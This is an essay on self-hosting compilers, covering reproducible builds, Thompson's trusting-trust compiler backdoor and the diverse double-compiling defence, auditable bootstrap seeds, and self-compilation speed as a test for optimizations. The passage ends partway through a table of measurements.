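GCC's comparison uses one machine and one seed. The formula B2 = C(S) includes neither, so two people with different computers and different seeds should get the same stage 2 from the same source, provided they both build a compiler for the same kind of processor.

Cox calls a build reproducible if someone can repeat it with all the same relevant inputs, which are the inputs that can change the output. If the source code is the only relevant input, he calls the build perfectly reproducible. He argues that only programs that build themselves can be perfectly reproducible. An ordinary program's binary depends on which compiler translated it, so the compiler is always another relevant input. With a self-hosting compiler, the source also determines the compiler that does the final translation.

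By Cox's account, Go met the standard in version 1.21, released in August 2023. The developers had to find every place where the machine running the build affected the result. Go's network library, for example, called C code, so its compiled form depended on the machine's C compiler. The developers stopped distributing that library in compiled form, and later built Go's own tools without any C. On ARM machines, the build checked for floating-point hardware and set the new compiler's defaults to match, so a compiler built on an ARM machine could differ from a cross-compiled one. They changed the build to assume this hardware was present unless the build was running on an ARM machine that lacked it. A Windows build also differed slightly because Windows uses backslashes in file paths.

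Google's developers now build each Go release on a Linux machine and a Windows machine, and publish it only if the archives match bit for bit. They also publish a program that lets anyone rebuild the releases and check them. The program ignores Apple's code signatures because outsiders can't reproduce them without Google's secret key. Go's *Reproducible Build Report* (2026) gives the results of running the program every day.

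An outsider who checks Go's downloads by rebuilding them with his own software found a mistake in Go 1.21.0, the release that Cox presented as the first perfectly reproducible one. As *verifying go reproducible builds* explains, Google had accidentally built the 32-bit ARM version with the setting `GOARM=7`, which selects a later generation of chips than the `GOARM=6` that reproduces the other releases. Anyone can still reproduce the file, but they need to know about this setting as well as have the source.

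Cox also used a Mac, with no Ubuntu software, to rebuild the Go package that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, distributes. His executables matched Ubuntu's exactly once he had found the one setting its packagers had changed and removed the symbol tables as they had. This is a stronger check than most. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) points out that people usually reproduce a build by repeating it in an identical environment from the supplier they are supposed to be checking. If the supplier's tools are at fault, everyone gets the same faulty binary.

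### What a match can establish

A successful comparison is decent evidence against accidental errors. Stage 1 and stage 2 consist of different instructions, so a mistake in translating one is unlikely to have the same effect in the other, and both have to translate a large program. According to the dissertation on compiler security, the test is popular because it finds many unintentional errors.

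A match between stages 2 and 3 is much weaker evidence that the compiler is correct. The proof shows that a correct compiler produces matching files, but an incorrect one can produce them too. Suppose the toy language also has a command `triple n`, and the programmer mistakenly gives it the rule for `double n`. If the compiler never uses `triple n` itself, the mistake doesn't affect how any stage works, and stages 2 and 3 match. They would also match if the compiler used `triple n` only to report errors in users' programs, because S has no such errors and that part of the compiler would never run during the build. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* makes a simpler version of this point, that the test covers only the features the compiler itself uses. Compiler projects need separate test programs for the rest.

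Proving the source correct would rule out the wrong rule for `triple n`, but it would not guarantee a correct binary either. In *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2*, Goerigk (2000) defined the "strong compiler bootstrap test", in which a compiler built in two rounds from an unverified seed has to reproduce itself exactly. He used ACL2, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the binary can still be wrong even if the source is verified and the test passes. Würthinger (2006), in *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2*, also concluded that such a compiler may produce wrong or even harmful output for one specific input. This can happen because a bad seed can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source and that each stage passes on to the next.

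If a deterministic compiler's stage 3 is identical to its stage 2, further rounds cannot change anything. Stage 2 produced stage 3 from the compiler's source, so stage 3, being the same file, must produce stage 3 again from that source. This is true whether or not the compiler is correct, so one with a wrong rule for `triple n` stays wrong in the same way however often it recompiles itself.

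## Can a self-compiling compiler carry something that is not in its source?

A compiler binary can contain a fact or a behaviour that its source code doesn't state, and it can pass it on to every later binary compiled from that source. Ken Thompson explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which begins with a harmless example from the C compiler and then uses the same mechanism for an attack.

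### The number that disappeared

C programmers write some invisible characters as a backslash and a letter. For example, `\n` means a new line, and the compiler replaces it with the newline's numeric code, which is 10 in ASCII, the usual table of character codes. Because the compiler is itself written in C, the part of its source that handles `\n` can use `\n` too. That part amounts to "for `\n`, output the code of `\n`", and the number 10 does not appear in it.

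This circular definition works only if the binary doing the compiling already has the number. Thompson's example is the vertical tab, `\v`. A programmer who adds "for `\v`, output the code of `\v`" gets an error message, because the existing binary can't translate `\v`. The programmer looks the character up in an ASCII chart, finds 11, and writes the number into the source for a single compilation:

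| Line in the compiler's source | Binary that compiles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| for `\v`, output the code of `\v` | the old binary | an error |
| for `\v`, output 11 | the old binary | a new binary that turns `\v` into 11 |
| for `\v`, output the code of `\v` | the new binary | another binary that turns `\v` into 11 |

From then on, the number 11 is in every binary but not in the source. The worked bootstrap had a similar step, when the programmer replaced `n + n + n + n` with `4 * n` as soon as the compiler accepted multiplication. The source still contained the rule for compiling a multiplication after that change, whereas the line deleted here was the only place in the source that gave the number.

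A person looked up the 11 and typed it in, and the binaries only copied it, so Thompson was being generous when he called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". If the programmer had typed 12 by mistake, the binaries would have copied 12, and stage 3 would still have matched stage 2.

### One source, several fixed points

In the notation of the three-stage proof, a binary B is a fixed point of the source S if B(S) = B. The proof showed that every correct seed leads to the same fixed point, provided that S specifies a single translation, C. A source that defines `\v` in terms of `\v` doesn't meet this condition, because it doesn't specify the character's number and the seed has to supply it. A seed that uses 11 therefore leads to a different fixed point from a seed that uses 12. The definition of the C language and the ASCII chart, rather than the compiler's source, determine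 which is right.

Thompson's attack violates a different condition, that the seed translates S correctly. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and compiled it into a version that also accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one, which recognised the compiler's own source and put both changes into the binary it produced. The inserted code has to include a copy of its own text, much like a program that prints itself. Thompson and his friends at college used to compete to write the shortest such program. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary, and removed both changes from the source. When that binary compiled the clean source, the new compiler still contained both changes.

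Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on an emulated Unix system of the 1970s. He compiled the same clean source with two binaries:

| Binary that compiles the clean source | Size of the result |
|---|---|
| Clean compiler | 10,724 bytes |
| Altered compiler | 12,918 bytes |

The clean compiler's output was the same size as the clean compiler. The altered compiler's first output differed from the altered compiler by a few bytes that held the source file's name, and after one more round the altered binary reproduced itself exactly. If S is the source, G the clean binary and E the altered one, then G(S) = G and E(S) = E. Both pass the comparison of stages 2 and 3. Recompiling never turns one into the other, so which one a user ends up with depends on the seed.

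A hidden behaviour could also be useful. Suppose someone hid an optimization in a compiler in this way, and it also sped up the compiler itself. The same source would then have two fixed points, one slow and one fast. Rebuilding with the fast binary would preserve its speed but not increase it, and rebuilding with the slow binary would never produce the fast one. In all these cases, self-compilation preserves what a person once put in, whether good or bad, and repeating it adds nothing new.

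In Thompson's first version of the attack, the altered compiler grew each time it compiled itself. Another group at Bell Labs copied the compiler and noticed the growth. Thompson told Cox that a bug had added an extra zero byte to a piece of text in every round, so the compiler gained nothing but zeros. The group experimented with the compiler until the attack stopped reproducing itself, apparently without finding out what they had stopped.

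The hidden code can also disappear by accident. It has to recognise the compiler's source to copy itself, so if programmers rewrite the passage it looks for, the next compiler binary won't contain it. An attacker can make this less likely by having the code look for any of several passages.

### Checking with a second compiler

Neither reading the source nor recompiling it with the suspect binary can reveal such an alteration. The best-known defence is diverse double-compiling. David A. Wheeler worked it out in a 2005 paper and in his 2009 dissertation on compiler security, which also restates Goerigk's theorem. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, he credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who described it in a few sentences and later forgot about it.

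Suppose A is the suspect binary and S is the source it supposedly came from. The tester picks a different compiler, T, that can compile S, and uses it as the seed:

```
X = T(S)             so X computes C
Y = X(S) = C(S)
compare Y with A, bit for bit
```

As in the three-stage proof, Y doesn't depend on the seed, so if A is the binary that S specifies for itself, Y and A are identical. If A is Thompson's altered compiler and T doesn't contain the alteration, Y will be the clean binary and won't match A. The comparison would also expose a `\v` wrongly set to 12, provided T had the right number.

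Wheeler complains that readers keep supposing that the method requires two compilers to produce the same code. It doesn't, and T may even generate code for another kind of processor. T can be slow, and it can be unable to compile anything except S. The method does have several conditions:

- T translates S correctly.
- T contains nothing hidden that would affect this particular test. It could be malicious in other ways.
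- The compiler that S describes is deterministic when it compiles S. T need not be.
- The tester can rely on the computer, the program that compares the files, and the copies of S and A.

Wheeler used theorem-proving software to derive the result from a formal version of these conditions, and a separate program checked the proof. The dissertation also covers compilers whose previous version had different source. In that case, the tester compiles the older source with T, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the newer source.

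A match proves that A corresponds to S, so people can find out what the compiler does by reading its source. They still have to read it, because S may contain errors or malicious code. Wheeler gives the example of a Microsoft compiler found in 2016 quietly adding calls that reported on the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not typically detect this. It also doesn't help if T and A contain the same alteration. An attacker would have to arrange this in advance for every compiler a tester might use, and the tester can choose T after the attack or write a new one.

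A mismatch shows that at least one condition is false, but not which one. When Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the trusted compiler, the results differed because of two innocent faults in tcc. A bug in its handling of small negative numbers made a self-compiled tcc use a longer form of some instructions. Tcc also stored certain numbers in twelve bytes but set only ten of them, so the last two contained whatever was already in memory. After he worked around both faults, the files matched exactly.

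He then applied diverse double-compiling to two small Lisp compilers by Goerigk, one of them deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. He was able to confirm the clean compiler and reject the corrupted one, and the bytes that differed pointed to code for a login program.

The largest test used GCC 3.0.4, with Intel's C compiler as T. It failed at first, and Wheeler spent a long time finding out why. Contrary to its documentation, GCC's build copied one support library from stage 1 into stage 2 instead of compiling it again, so the seed had produced part of the "self-compiled" GCC. After he forced a full rebuild, the results were identical. This is good evidence that the method works on a large compiler, but Wheeler had built the tested binary himself, so it is little evidence about whether the GCC that people were using was clean. Aaron Hatcher had earlier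 tried the method on versions of GCC from Fedora, a Linux distribution, but failed because Fedora's makers hadn't kept all the information needed to recreate them. Wheeler credits Hatcher's attempts with insights that helped the later test.

Wheeler knows of at least one real release that has been tested with diverse double-compiling, the C compiler in GNU Mes, a project that helps to build systems from source. Testers compiled it on three Linux distributions, using three major versions of GCC, and got identical binaries. Wheeler says this adds only limited confidence because all three trusted compilers were GCC and the distributions share many components. The testers later used tcc as well.

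### Seeds small enough to read

Thompson could have hidden his code in any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, or in the processor's microcode. According to *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026), one tampered seed can preserve an alteration while a whole Linux distribution rebuilds itself from unmodified source. For this reason, some developers want to rebuild everything from a seed small enough for a person to check in full.

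GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced such a chain in 2023. Guix is a system that builds its software packages from source, and its seed for x86 processors is a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits and comments, drops the comments, and writes each pair of digits as one byte. The digits `58` in the source become the byte 58 in the binary, a processor instruction. Someone who knows the instruction set can compare the source and the binary by eye, without a compiler, so GNU Guix counts the binary as source.

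The altered compiler that Cox ran was 2,194 bytes larger than the clean one, and that difference is about six times the size of the entire hex0 program. A smaller alteration may be possible, but hiding one in hex0's 357 bytes would be hard because people have read them.

The manuals of Guix and GNU Mes list the steps from hex0 to GCC. In outline they are:

| Program, in the order of building | What it does |
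|---|---|
| hex0 | turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1, hex2, M0 and M1 | add labels and names for instructions |
| M2-Planet | compiles part of C |
| Mes | runs Scheme, including a C compiler written in Scheme |
| TinyCC (tcc) | compiles most of C |
| GCC 2.95.3, later GCC 4.9.4 | compile the rest of the system |

Hex0 is self-hosting, and running it on its own source gives the same 357 bytes every time. The other programs in the table exist because people wrote source code for them. In *The Full Source Bootstrap*, the developer janneke (2022) supplied the changes that connected the bottom of this chain to Mes, a connection another developer had called the "holy grail of bootstrappability".

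Besides the seed, Guix's build still relies on a ready-made binary of Guile, another Scheme system, to direct the early steps. This binary is about 25 MiB, more than 70,000 times the size of hex0, and altering it could in principle affect everything built after it. The build also depends on an operating system and the hardware. The makers of *stage0 posix*, which provides the first steps of the chain, report that a related project called live-bootstrap has removed the need for an operating system, down to the computer's firmware.

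A newer project, pnut, starts from the shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. *The Design of a Self-Compiling C Transpiler Targeting POSIX Shell* (2024) describes pnut as a C compiler that can translate itself into a readable shell script. Anyone with a standard shell can run the script and use it to build larger compilers. A shell is far too large to check byte by byte, so the project relies on having several shells, including bash, dash and zsh, that should all produce the same result. This applies diverse double-compiling from the first step.

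In *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell*, Huberdeau reported in February 2026 that pnut could build itself and TinyCC this way. He was still packaging the steps so that others could repeat them. The project's ultimate goal is a fully reproducible and auditable bootstrap of GCC, according to *Pnut*, a page by its funder, the NLnet foundation.

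## Why does a better optimizer speed up its own compiler only once?

An optimizer can make its own compiler faster, but it can't make itself better at optimizing, because an optimized program must give the same answers as the original. A compiler's answers are the code it generates, so the faster compiler still generates the same code. Stage 3 equals stage 2, which shows that recompiling soon stops changing anything.

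### Faster, with the same choices

An optimized compiler is no better at optimizing its own source than the slow version was, because an optimizer must preserve the output of the program it works on, and a compiler's output is machine code. Just as the optimizer must preserve the sums that a payroll program calculates, it must preserve every instruction that the compiler would emit for every possible program. The fast compiler therefore makes the same choices as the slow one about what to optimize and how. It must still reduce the coin program to a single stored number if the slow compiler did, and it must still miss any needless addition that the slow compiler missed. Only the time and memory that the compiler uses can change.

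A programmer who noticed the needless addition would add a rule to the compiler to catch it. The optimizer can't do this because it treats the source as an exact description of the function the programmer wants and has no information about what the function is for. It handles a compiler exactly as it handles a payroll program, where a different answer would be a bug. Even if the source were labelled as a program for producing fast code, the optimizer would need a way to find a better translation rule and recognise it as better, which is the work compiler writers do.

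A stronger optimizer, meaning one that takes more off the running time of the programs it compiles, also speeds up the compiler, because the compiler is one of those programs. That added speed doesn't make the optimizer any stronger, because the optimizer finds the same savings as before, only sooner. The exception is an optimizer that stops searching at a time limit, since a faster one would get further.

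Running an optimizer several times over the same program differs from recompiling the compiler. Keep and Dybvig write in *A Nanopass Framework for Commercial Compiler Development* that a setting in Chez Scheme determines whether the part that simplifies the source program runs once, more than once or not at all. A second run may well find more to simplify, because the first can leave behind new constants to fold. But the setting applies to every program the compiler compiles, including its own source. If the developers choose two runs, the compiler's source gets two runs, and recompiling it with the resulting compiler repeats the same two runs on the same source.

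### A hundred-second compiler

Suppose a compiler takes 100 seconds to compile its own source. Its developers add a pass, which is one more trip through the program to look for ways to make it faster. The pass adds 10 percent to the work of compiling any program, and it cuts the running time of every program the compiler produces by 25 percent, including the compiler itself. The pass adds too little source code to matter. A user of the compiler has a program that runs for 60 seconds.

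| Binary | Applies the new pass to what it compiles | Its own code has had the new pass | Time to compile the compiler | Run time of the user's program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old compiler | no | no | 100 s | 60 s |
| Stage 1 | yes | no | 110 s | 45 s |
| Stage 2 | yes | yes | 82.5 s | 45 s |
| Stage 3 | yes | yes | 82.5 s | 45 s |

The old compiler built stage 1, so stage 1 runs at the old speed, and it does 10 percent more work. Stage 1 applies the new pass when it compiles the compiler's source into stage 2, which does the same work as stage 1 in three-quarters of the time. Stage 2 translates code by the same rules as stage 1, so stage 3 is identical to stage 2 and takes as long to run.

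The user's program runs in 45 seconds once stage 1 has compiled it, and stage 2 would produce exactly the same file. Users therefore get the full speedup in their own programs from stage 1, the slowest compiler in the table, before the compiler itself has become any faster. The second round only shortens compile time.

Building stage 2 is still worthwhile. It takes 110 seconds of machine time, but stage 2 then saves 27.5 seconds on every job as large as the compiler, so four such jobs make up for the build time. Building stage 3 takes another 82.5 seconds and saves no further time.

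### When a pass pays for itself

*Session 28*, a set of notes for a compiler course, lists three requirements for an optimization. It must preserve the program's meaning, and it should improve something measurable and be worth the added work. Developers of a self-hosting compiler can check the third requirement by timing the compiler on its own source, because the compiler spends time running the pass but also saves time by having been optimized with it.

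Let T be the time the old compiler takes to compile the compiler, c the share of extra work that a new pass adds, and g the share that it takes off the compiler's own running time. Then:

```
old compiler      T
stage 1           T × (1 + c)
stage 2           T × (1 + c) × (1 − g)
```

The pass repays its cost if stage 2 is faster than the old compiler, so the condition is

```
(1 + c)(1 − g) < 1,     or equivalently     g > c / (1 + c)
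```

In the example, 1.10 × 0.75 is 0.825, comfortably below 1. The smallest saving that would have been enough is 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9.1 percent. Dearer passes have to save more:

| Work the pass adds (c) | Saving it must exceed (g) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50% |

The percentage of running time that a new pass must save to break even is always smaller than the percentage it adds, because the pass is part of the compiler and speeds up its own code too. The difference is small for a fast pass and large for a slow one. Developers have to time stage 2 to tell whether a pass breaks even. If they time only stage 1, they see the added time but not the saving, so every new pass seems to slow the compiler down.

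The test would be pointless if the gain compounded. If a pass adds 10 percent to the compiler's work and saves only 5 percent, stage 2 takes 104.5 percent of the old time, so the pass fails. If every further round saved another 5 percent, stage 3 would take about 99.3 percent and the pass would succeed. With enough rounds, any saving would outweigh any added work, and developers would never have a reason to reject a pass for slowing the compiler. They do reject such passes, because they know that stage 2 already has the full speedup.

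A compiler can still become faster year after year, but each improvement needs a new idea and someone to write the code. If the developers in the example later write another pass that adds 5 percent to the work and saves 10 percent, the time falls from 82.5 to about 78 seconds and stays there.

*Modula-2 and Oberon* (Wirth, 2006) describes a step of this kind. Wirth designed both languages after Pascal, and he and Jürg Gutknecht wrote an operating system, also called Oberon, in the second. Their computers used a National Semiconductor processor with a special instruction for calling a procedure in another module, a separately compiled part of a program. Colleagues who moved Oberon to other processors had to use ordinary branch instructions, which continue at another place in the program. Wirth wondered how ordinary branches would perform on his own machine, so he rewrote the part of the compiler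 that chooses instructions. The programs it produced ran up to 50 percent faster, taking up to a third less time.

The manufacturer had redesigned the processor more than once since 1985 without changing its instruction set, and simple instructions had become much faster than complicated ones. The old compiler could run on the new chips, but no matter how many times it recompiled itself there, it would have kept emitting the slow instruction, because its source code specified it.

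### Wirth's benchmark

Wirth applied the break-even test to his own compilers, according to Michael Franz in *Oberon*. Franz, who joined Wirth's group at ETH Zürich early in the Oberon project, recalls that Wirth judged a compiler's quality by how long it took to compile itself, and accepted an optimization only if it sped up the compiler enough to make up for the compile time it added. Franz doesn't know where the idea came from and thinks Wirth may well have invented it.

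In *A Forgotten Principle of Compiler Design*, Hague (2012) approvingly quotes a slightly looser version from Franz. It adds a second measure, the size of the compiler's binary, and requires a new feature to bring a net improvement in at least one of the two. A pass that slowed the compiler slightly could then be kept if it also made the compiler smaller.

Wirth also used the measure to decide what to remove from the compiler. A compiler keeps a symbol table, a record of the names in a program and what each refers to. Wirth's compiler stored the names in a sorted tree for fast lookup, and also in a plain list in order of declaration. He decided that a typical part of a program didn't contain enough names to justify the tree, and replaced it with a simple list. His doctoral students, including Franz, were horrified because the tree was elegant, had taken time to write and worked well. But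 the new compiler was smaller and faster. Mössenböck mentions measurements showing that a procedure usually declares no more than ten names, and a list that short takes hardly any time to search.

A change to how the compiler looks up names, such as this list, speeds up the compiler one stage earlier than a new optimization does. It doesn't change the emitted code, so stage 1 gets the full speedup and stage 2 adds nothing. With a new optimization, stage 1 is slower and the speedup comes in stage 2.

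The largest improvement on record for Wirth's compilers also came from a change of method. His group's first Modula-2 compiler, from 1977, ran on a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. That was too little to compile a program in one pass, so the compiler used seven, each writing its results to disk for the next to read. Later versions had five passes and then four. In 1984, with more memory on the group's own computer, the Lilith, Wirth wrote a compiler that needed only one pass and avoided most of the disk reads and writes.

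Wirth's accounts differ on how much this helped. In his memo *A Single-pass Modula-2 Compiler for Lilith* (1984, revised 1985), he wrote that the new compiler was about four times as fast as the earlier ones. His 2006 history gives a larger improvement, and his web page about his projects, quoted in the forum thread *Source code for the Lilith's single pass Modula-2 compiler* (2022), gives a far larger one.

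| Account | Earlier compiler's time to compile itself | Single-pass compiler's time |
|---|---|---|
| Memo of 1984–85 | not given | about 80 seconds |
| History of 2006 | some 4 minutes | 45 seconds |
| Project page | half an hour | under 2 minutes |

The memo was written at the time of the work, so its figure of 80 seconds is the most reliable for the compiler as it then stood. The 45 seconds could refer to a later version, or Wirth may have misremembered after twenty years. The half hour probably refers to an older predecessor than the one that took four minutes, though the page doesn't specify which predecessor. All three accounts support a large gain, and the memo's factor of four is the safest estimate of its size.

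Self-compilation time fell partly because the compiler's source became shorter. According to the project page, the new compiler has about 5,000 lines and its predecessor had 10,000. If the predecessor that took four minutes was that size, it compiled about 42 lines a second, and the new one, at 45 seconds, compiles about 111. The new compiler would then be 2.7 times as fast per line, with the rest of the improvement due to the shorter source. Comparing the speed of two compilers by their self-compilation times therefore requires accounting for the length of their source. Wirth didn't need to separate the two effects, because he wanted his compilers to be short as well as fast.

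Wirth kept to the same style in Oberon. The whole system, including its compiler, text editor and windows, took up less than 200 kilobytes of memory and compiled itself in under 40 seconds on a 25-megahertz machine. By 2006 he thought processors had become so fast that compilation speed no longer mattered. He wasn't pleased, because he thought fast hardware had let programmers get away with writing bad software.

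### Chez Scheme's rule

The developers of Chez Scheme adopted the same test for a practical reason. Most Lisp systems of the time interpreted the expressions a programmer typed in. Chez Scheme compiled each expression before running it, so a slow compiler kept the programmer waiting. While preparing version 2, released in 1987, Dybvig and his student Bob Hieb added optimizations for loops and for the language's basic operations. After bootstrapping, the compiler was faster overall, even with the extra work of performing these optimizations. At some point the two made this a requirement and discarded any optimization that didn't save the compiler at least as much time as it added. Several failed, including an early source optimizer, which rewrote Scheme programs as simpler Scheme programs before the rest of the compiler processed them.

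Two later releases passed this test. For version 4, released in 1991, Dybvig and Hieb wanted the compiler to make better use of registers, the few storage places inside the processor that it can reach fastest. They briefly considered graph colouring, in which the compiler builds a graph linking any two variables the program needs at the same time, then assigns registers like colours so that linked variables never share one. They rejected it, partly because it would have taken too long for an interactive system, and devised their own faster method. Together with the release's other changes, this method made compiled programs about 50 percent faster and the compiler itself 30 percent faster, despite the added passes.

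In version 5, Dybvig made calls to local procedures faster. Until then, compiled programs had usually checked at every such call that they were calling a procedure, even where the compiler could have known. Benchmarks he had adapted to use local calls improved by 15 to 50 percent, and the compiler became about 25 percent faster on average.

The improvement also sped up parts of the system that the developers had moved into Scheme. For version 3, they rewrote the reader, which turns typed text into Scheme data, from C into Scheme. They expected the new reader to be somewhat slower, but it was faster, probably in part because the Scheme code was easier to tune. Version 4's better use of registers then made it even faster. This improvement to the Scheme compiler would not have sped up a reader written in C.

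The rule also had a drawback, which became clear in 1996. Suresh Jagannathan and Andrew Wright had written an optimizer that did inlining on Scheme programs before Chez Scheme compiled them, replacing calls to a procedure with copies of its contents. Dybvig's team had abandoned the same general kind of optimizer years earlier. Some of the speedup Jagannathan and Wright reported came from turning global calls into local ones, which Chez Scheme already handled well, but a good deal remained after Dybvig allowed for that.

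Their analysis was far too slow for Dybvig's compiler, and so was a faster version by his student Mike Ashley. Dybvig and another student, Oscar Waddell, then spent months on an inliner whose running time would grow only in proportion to the size of the program. It tries every possible inlining and gives up on an attempt once the result grows too large or takes too long. Its code was at least comparable to that of the slow optimizers on every benchmark and clearly better on a few. The rule had kept a useful optimization out of the compiler for years, but the team's insistence on speed also led them to a faster way of doing it.

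### Is a compiler a fair test program?

Timing a compiler on its own source measures an optimization's effect on only one program, which may not be typical. Hague, who designs video games, likes the principle but points out that the Oberon compiler does little floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on fractions). An optimization for such arithmetic might fail the test because it neither speeds up the compiler nor shrinks it, even if it greatly helps a game. Go's compiler may also be atypical, since Cox says it works mostly on trees and linked lists.

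Users also run programs far more often than they compile them. Suppose a pass for floating-point arithmetic adds 10 percent to compile time and does nothing for the compiler's own speed. By the break-even rule it fails, since (1 + 0.10)(1 − 0) is 1.10. Now suppose someone uses the compiler for a weather simulation that takes 10 seconds to compile and an hour to run, and the pass takes a quarter off the run. The user waits one second longer for the compiler and saves fifteen minutes on every run. What matters to this user is a different comparison:

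```
added compile time  <  number of runs × time saved per run
```

The two conditions are almost unrelated, because the first depends on how the compiler spends its time and the second on how the user's program spends its time.

Franz defends the test by arguing that compilers are substantial programs, so the test tries an optimization on real and varied code. That is a fair reason to prefer it to tiny benchmarks, but it doesn't address Hague's objection, because even a large program may do no arithmetic with fractions.

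A better defence is that programmers are users too, and they compile all day. Mössenböck argues that even five or ten seconds per module can seem too long when a small change means recompiling several modules, and that programmers get much more done without interruptions. In some systems, people who only run programs wait for the compiler too. For example, a "just-in-time" compiler often translates Java programs while they run. Franz saw this as a return of Wirth's style of compiling, and complained that its new adopters didn't always credit Wirth.

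Wirth's admirers also deny that users lost much. Mössenböck thinks a compiler should produce good code for common things such as procedure calls and array accesses, and that programmers can make most of the remaining improvements themselves in the source. He cites measurements in which plain Oberon compilers for three kinds of processor produced code as fast as the standard C compiler's optimized code. The exception was IBM's RS/6000, which could carry out several instructions at once. The Oberon compiler for that processor needed heavy optimization, including careful rearrangement of the instructions, to match the C compiler's code.

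Franz's account is less favourable. He says that Wirth-style compilers generally couldn't quite compete on the newer processors, mainly because their rivals used graph colouring to assign registers. Both men had worked with Wirth, and the C compilers in these comparisons date from the 1990s or before. The evidence supports the claim that simple compilers did well on the older machines, but it gives little reason to think they would do well against a modern optimizer.

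### A compiler that broke the rule

Chez Scheme's developers later accepted a compiler that failed the test. Keep and Dybvig presented it in 2013. They described the old compiler as "almost absurdly fast", and it could compile its own source in about three seconds. It had ten large passes. To make the compiler easier to maintain, they replaced the last five with about fifty small ones, each with a single main task. They also adopted graph colouring, which Dybvig had rejected more than twenty years earlier. They allowed the new compiler to take up to twice as long as the old one, and didn't require the new passes to save as much compile time as they added.

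They compared the two compilers on a large set of benchmarks, using 32-bit and 64-bit code with run-time type checks on and off:

| Setting | Programs ran faster by | Compile time, old compiler = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, checks on | 26.6% | 1.71 |
| 64-bit, checks on | 22.0% | 1.75 |
| 32-bit, checks off | 22.3% | 1.64 |
| 64-bit, checks off | 15.0% | 1.71 |

Averaged over the four settings, the compiled programs ran 21.5 percent faster, and compiling them took 1.70 times as long. The new compiler was presumably bootstrapped before the timing, as Chez Scheme's compilers are, so its own code had already benefited from the better optimizer. In that case (1 + c)(1 − g) equals 1.70 for the whole set of changes, while the old rule would have required a value below 1. If the compiler gained as much speed as the average benchmark, it was doing more than twice the work of the old one. Keep and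 Dybvig timed both compilers on the benchmarks and not on the compilers' own source, but self-compilation is very unlikely to have reversed such a clear result.

This was probably a good trade for most users. If the old compiler's three seconds also grew by 70 percent, they would become about five. But when Dybvig and Hieb adopted their rule, computers were so much slower that the same increase would have been a real nuisance at the keyboard.

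Two of the benchmarks, Similix and Soft Scheme, call the compiler while they run. Similix specialises programs for inputs it knows in advance, and Soft Scheme works out what types of data a program uses. Both took between 22 and 54 percent longer under the new compiler, depending on the setting, because the extra time spent compiling was greater than the time saved by the better optimization of their own code.

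## How large is the one-time gain in real compilers?

Rebuilding a modern compiler with stronger optimizations usually makes it about 5 to 15 percent faster. Developers have published measurements for GCC, Go's compiler, the Rust compiler rustc, and Clang, a C and C++ compiler based on LLVM. They all measured compile time, because the rebuilt compilers emit the same code as before.

Rustc is only partly self-hosting. It compiles its own front half, which is written in Rust and reads and checks programs. Its back half, LLVM, does most of the optimizing and generates the machine code. LLVM is written in C++, so Clang compiles it.

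### What each technique changes in the binary

Profile-guided optimization (PGO) optimizes a program using a record of how it behaves in use. *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler* (Woerister, 2020) describes three steps. Developers first build a copy of the compiler with extra code that counts events as it runs. They then compile a range of typical programs with this copy and save the counts in a file called the profile. Finally, they rebuild the compiler using the profile. The optimizer can then copy a procedure's contents into the places that call it most often, keep the busiest variables in registers, and place code that runs together in nearby parts of the binary.

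GCC's developers fitted these steps into the three-stage build. *Enhancements to profiledbootstrap*, a proposal on their mailing list, describes the process. Stage 1 compiles a GCC with counters. That GCC compiles another copy of GCC while the counters record the work. The new copy then uses the record to compile the final version, so GCC's profile comes from compiling GCC.

Link-time optimization (LTO) lets the optimizer work on more of the program at once. Compilers normally optimize a large program in pieces so that several processor cores can share the work. Rustc consists of more than fifty packages, and the build splits each into as many as 16 pieces. The optimizer processes each piece without access to the others. With LTO, it optimizes the pieces again, together, when the linker joins them, and can, for example, copy a short procedure from one package into another that calls it. LTO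 comes in a quick version, thin LTO, and a slower, more thorough one, fat LTO.

BOLT rearranges the machine code in a finished binary without recompiling it. Panchenko and colleagues (2018) built it at Facebook for the large programs on the company's servers. It uses a profile to put blocks of code that run often side by side and move rarely used ones elsewhere. More of the code the processor needs then fits in the instruction cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used code.

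One example of what profile-guided optimization (PGO) misses comes from a copy of Clang that Clang had compiled with a profile. A short block of instructions that never ran lay between two blocks that had each run more than 1.6 million times. The block came from a line of source that ran often elsewhere in Clang. The optimizer had copied that line into a procedure where it was never used, and only a profile of the binary itself could show that this copy never ran.

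A profile is an input that the compiler's source doesn't contain, so the source alone no longer determines the binary as it did in the three-stage proof. Rust's build servers store compiled pieces of LLVM and reuse them when nothing has changed, but this works poorly for builds that use a profile, because the profile differs each time. GCC's profiled build, as the proposal describes it, skips the comparison of stages, so the final compiler could be broken without the build detecting it.

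Rust had a failure of this kind, which Kobzol describes in *How to improve Rust compiler's CI in 2023* (2023). Link-time optimization caused faulty code in the Windows version of rustc, and nobody noticed for several months, until the fault reached the stable release and broke users' programs. The project had been testing ordinary builds of the compiler but distributing optimized ones. Kobzol added a step that runs a large part of the test suite on the optimized compiler.

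### The measurements

The figures for BOLT on Clang and GCC come from Panchenko and colleagues. Woerister measured PGO on rustc and also quotes Mozilla's result for Clang. The later rustc figures come from Kobzol's *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (2022), and Go's figure comes from the Go 1.21 release notes.

| Compiler and year | Technique added | Compared with | Test | Result |
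|---|---|---|---|---|
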